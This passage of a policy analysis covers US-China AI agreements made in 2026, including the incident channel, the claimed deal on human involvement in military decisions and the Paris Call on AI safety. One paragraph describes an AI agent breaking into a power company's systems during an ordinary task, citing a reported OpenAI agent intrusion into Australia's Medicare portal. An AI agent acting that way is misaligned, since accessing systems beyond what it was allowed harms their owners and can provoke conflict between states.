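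Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the AI agreement, and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one. The two accounts match closely on substance, but the White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, which is missing from the Chinese list. Xinhua calls the new talks the "AI Dialogue" and the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", though both names refer to AI in general.

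The incident channel could be useful even between rivals. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company while doing an ordinary task, much as OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick call could explain the mistake, but only if the company had noticed it, which took two months in the Australian case. Beijing might also not believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway agent too.

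Neither government's account defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or requires anybody to use the channel.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. An American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect the same day. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

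Trump opposed global rules but not all cooperation. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Trump called for the two countries to work together more closely on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xi asked for more coordination against AI's security risks.

The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a more definite account, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

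| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue, next session by November | AI Dialogue, next session in November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Using the term "super intelligence" | Agreed | Not mentioned |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
| Human control of AI in general | Not part of Bessent's account | Requested by Xi |

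Bessent's account may still be accurate even though China has not mentioned military decisions. Official summaries of such meetings leave out a great deal, and Xi's call for AI to remain under human control is consistent with what Bessent described. But without a joint text, Washington would find it hard to accuse Beijing of breaking the agreement.

Bessent also gave two versions of the rule. In one, humans must take part in "any military decisions". In the other, AI must not act alone in "major military actions", and a human must be involved before a major operation begins. The second is far weaker, because a general could meet it by ordering an attack and then letting thousands of drones choose their own targets. The first, read literally, might rule out the automatic defences that navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles faster than a person can react.

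In the same interview, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His position is consistent if the agreement covers only how armies use AI, but it doesn't support limiting how capable AI may become.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. After Beijing, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) predicted four meetings in 2026, of which Miami would be the last. According to AsiaOne, tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce are still to be settled there.

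### The Paris Call

On 9 November, ten days before Shenzhen, President Macron held a meeting in Paris that produced a wider declaration on the safety of advanced AI. The first six countries to sign were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI.

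According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US government, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although Bessent joined the discussion. Neither China nor any Chinese company signed. The declaration therefore covers some of the leading American developers through their own promises, but the US government, which could enforce those promises, has made no commitment.

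Britain's signature is interesting because it refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, which it found too vague on governance and national security. The new text is more specific. It names cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control as dangers, and the signatories promise to:

- develop a common framework for testing frontier models, and publish results that are not sensitive
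- share information about serious incidents and early signs of danger
- give whistleblowers confidential channels and protect them from retaliation
- build in ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use (this promise applies to developers)

The last promise covers unreleased models, which both European laws largely leave unregulated. But the declaration sets no common level of risk at which a company must shut a model down, so each company decides for itself. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

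The Dutch government classes the declaration as a diplomatic statement, so it creates no legal duties. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification, probably as a late revision, since the Canadian page notes that the statement was still being updated. The signatories did not say how they would verify anything.

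The declaration contains no exemption for national security, and there is little need for one because a government could ignore the declaration for defence reasons without breaking any law.

### Which steps bind, and which limits rivals accept

Of the steps above, only the EU's AI Act has legal force today:

| Step | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Its companies must comply in Europe | Its companies must comply in Europe | Binding |
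| Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | Not eligible to sign | Binding on parties once in force |
| Military AI summit texts | Endorsed two of three | Endorsed one of three | None |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed | None |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | No treaty |
| Military decisions, Shenzhen | Agreed, according to Bessent | Has not confirmed it | None |
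| Paris Call | Did not sign | Did not sign | None |

The measures that both Washington and Beijing have clearly accepted did not require either country to give up a model, a chip or a line of research, or to admit inspectors. Each would also have reason to follow them even if the other cheated. An American president who keeps nuclear decisions under human control is no worse off for doing so if China secretly automates its own. By contrast, a country that kept to a limit on training runs while its rival cheated could fall behind.

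The American government will cooperate more closely on AI when the purpose is to protect its advantage over China. In mid-November it joined eight partners in an effort to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to Chinese risks, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Belfield's chip agreement would need this kind of cooperation among suppliers, but this effort lacks the safety standards that might let China join.

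Small agreements between rivals have sometimes led to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later. But they did not agree to limit their nuclear missiles until 1972, by which time satellites could count the launchers. If AI agreements also took nine years to reach a first limit, and algorithms became only three times more efficient each year, the computing needed to train a given model would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time.
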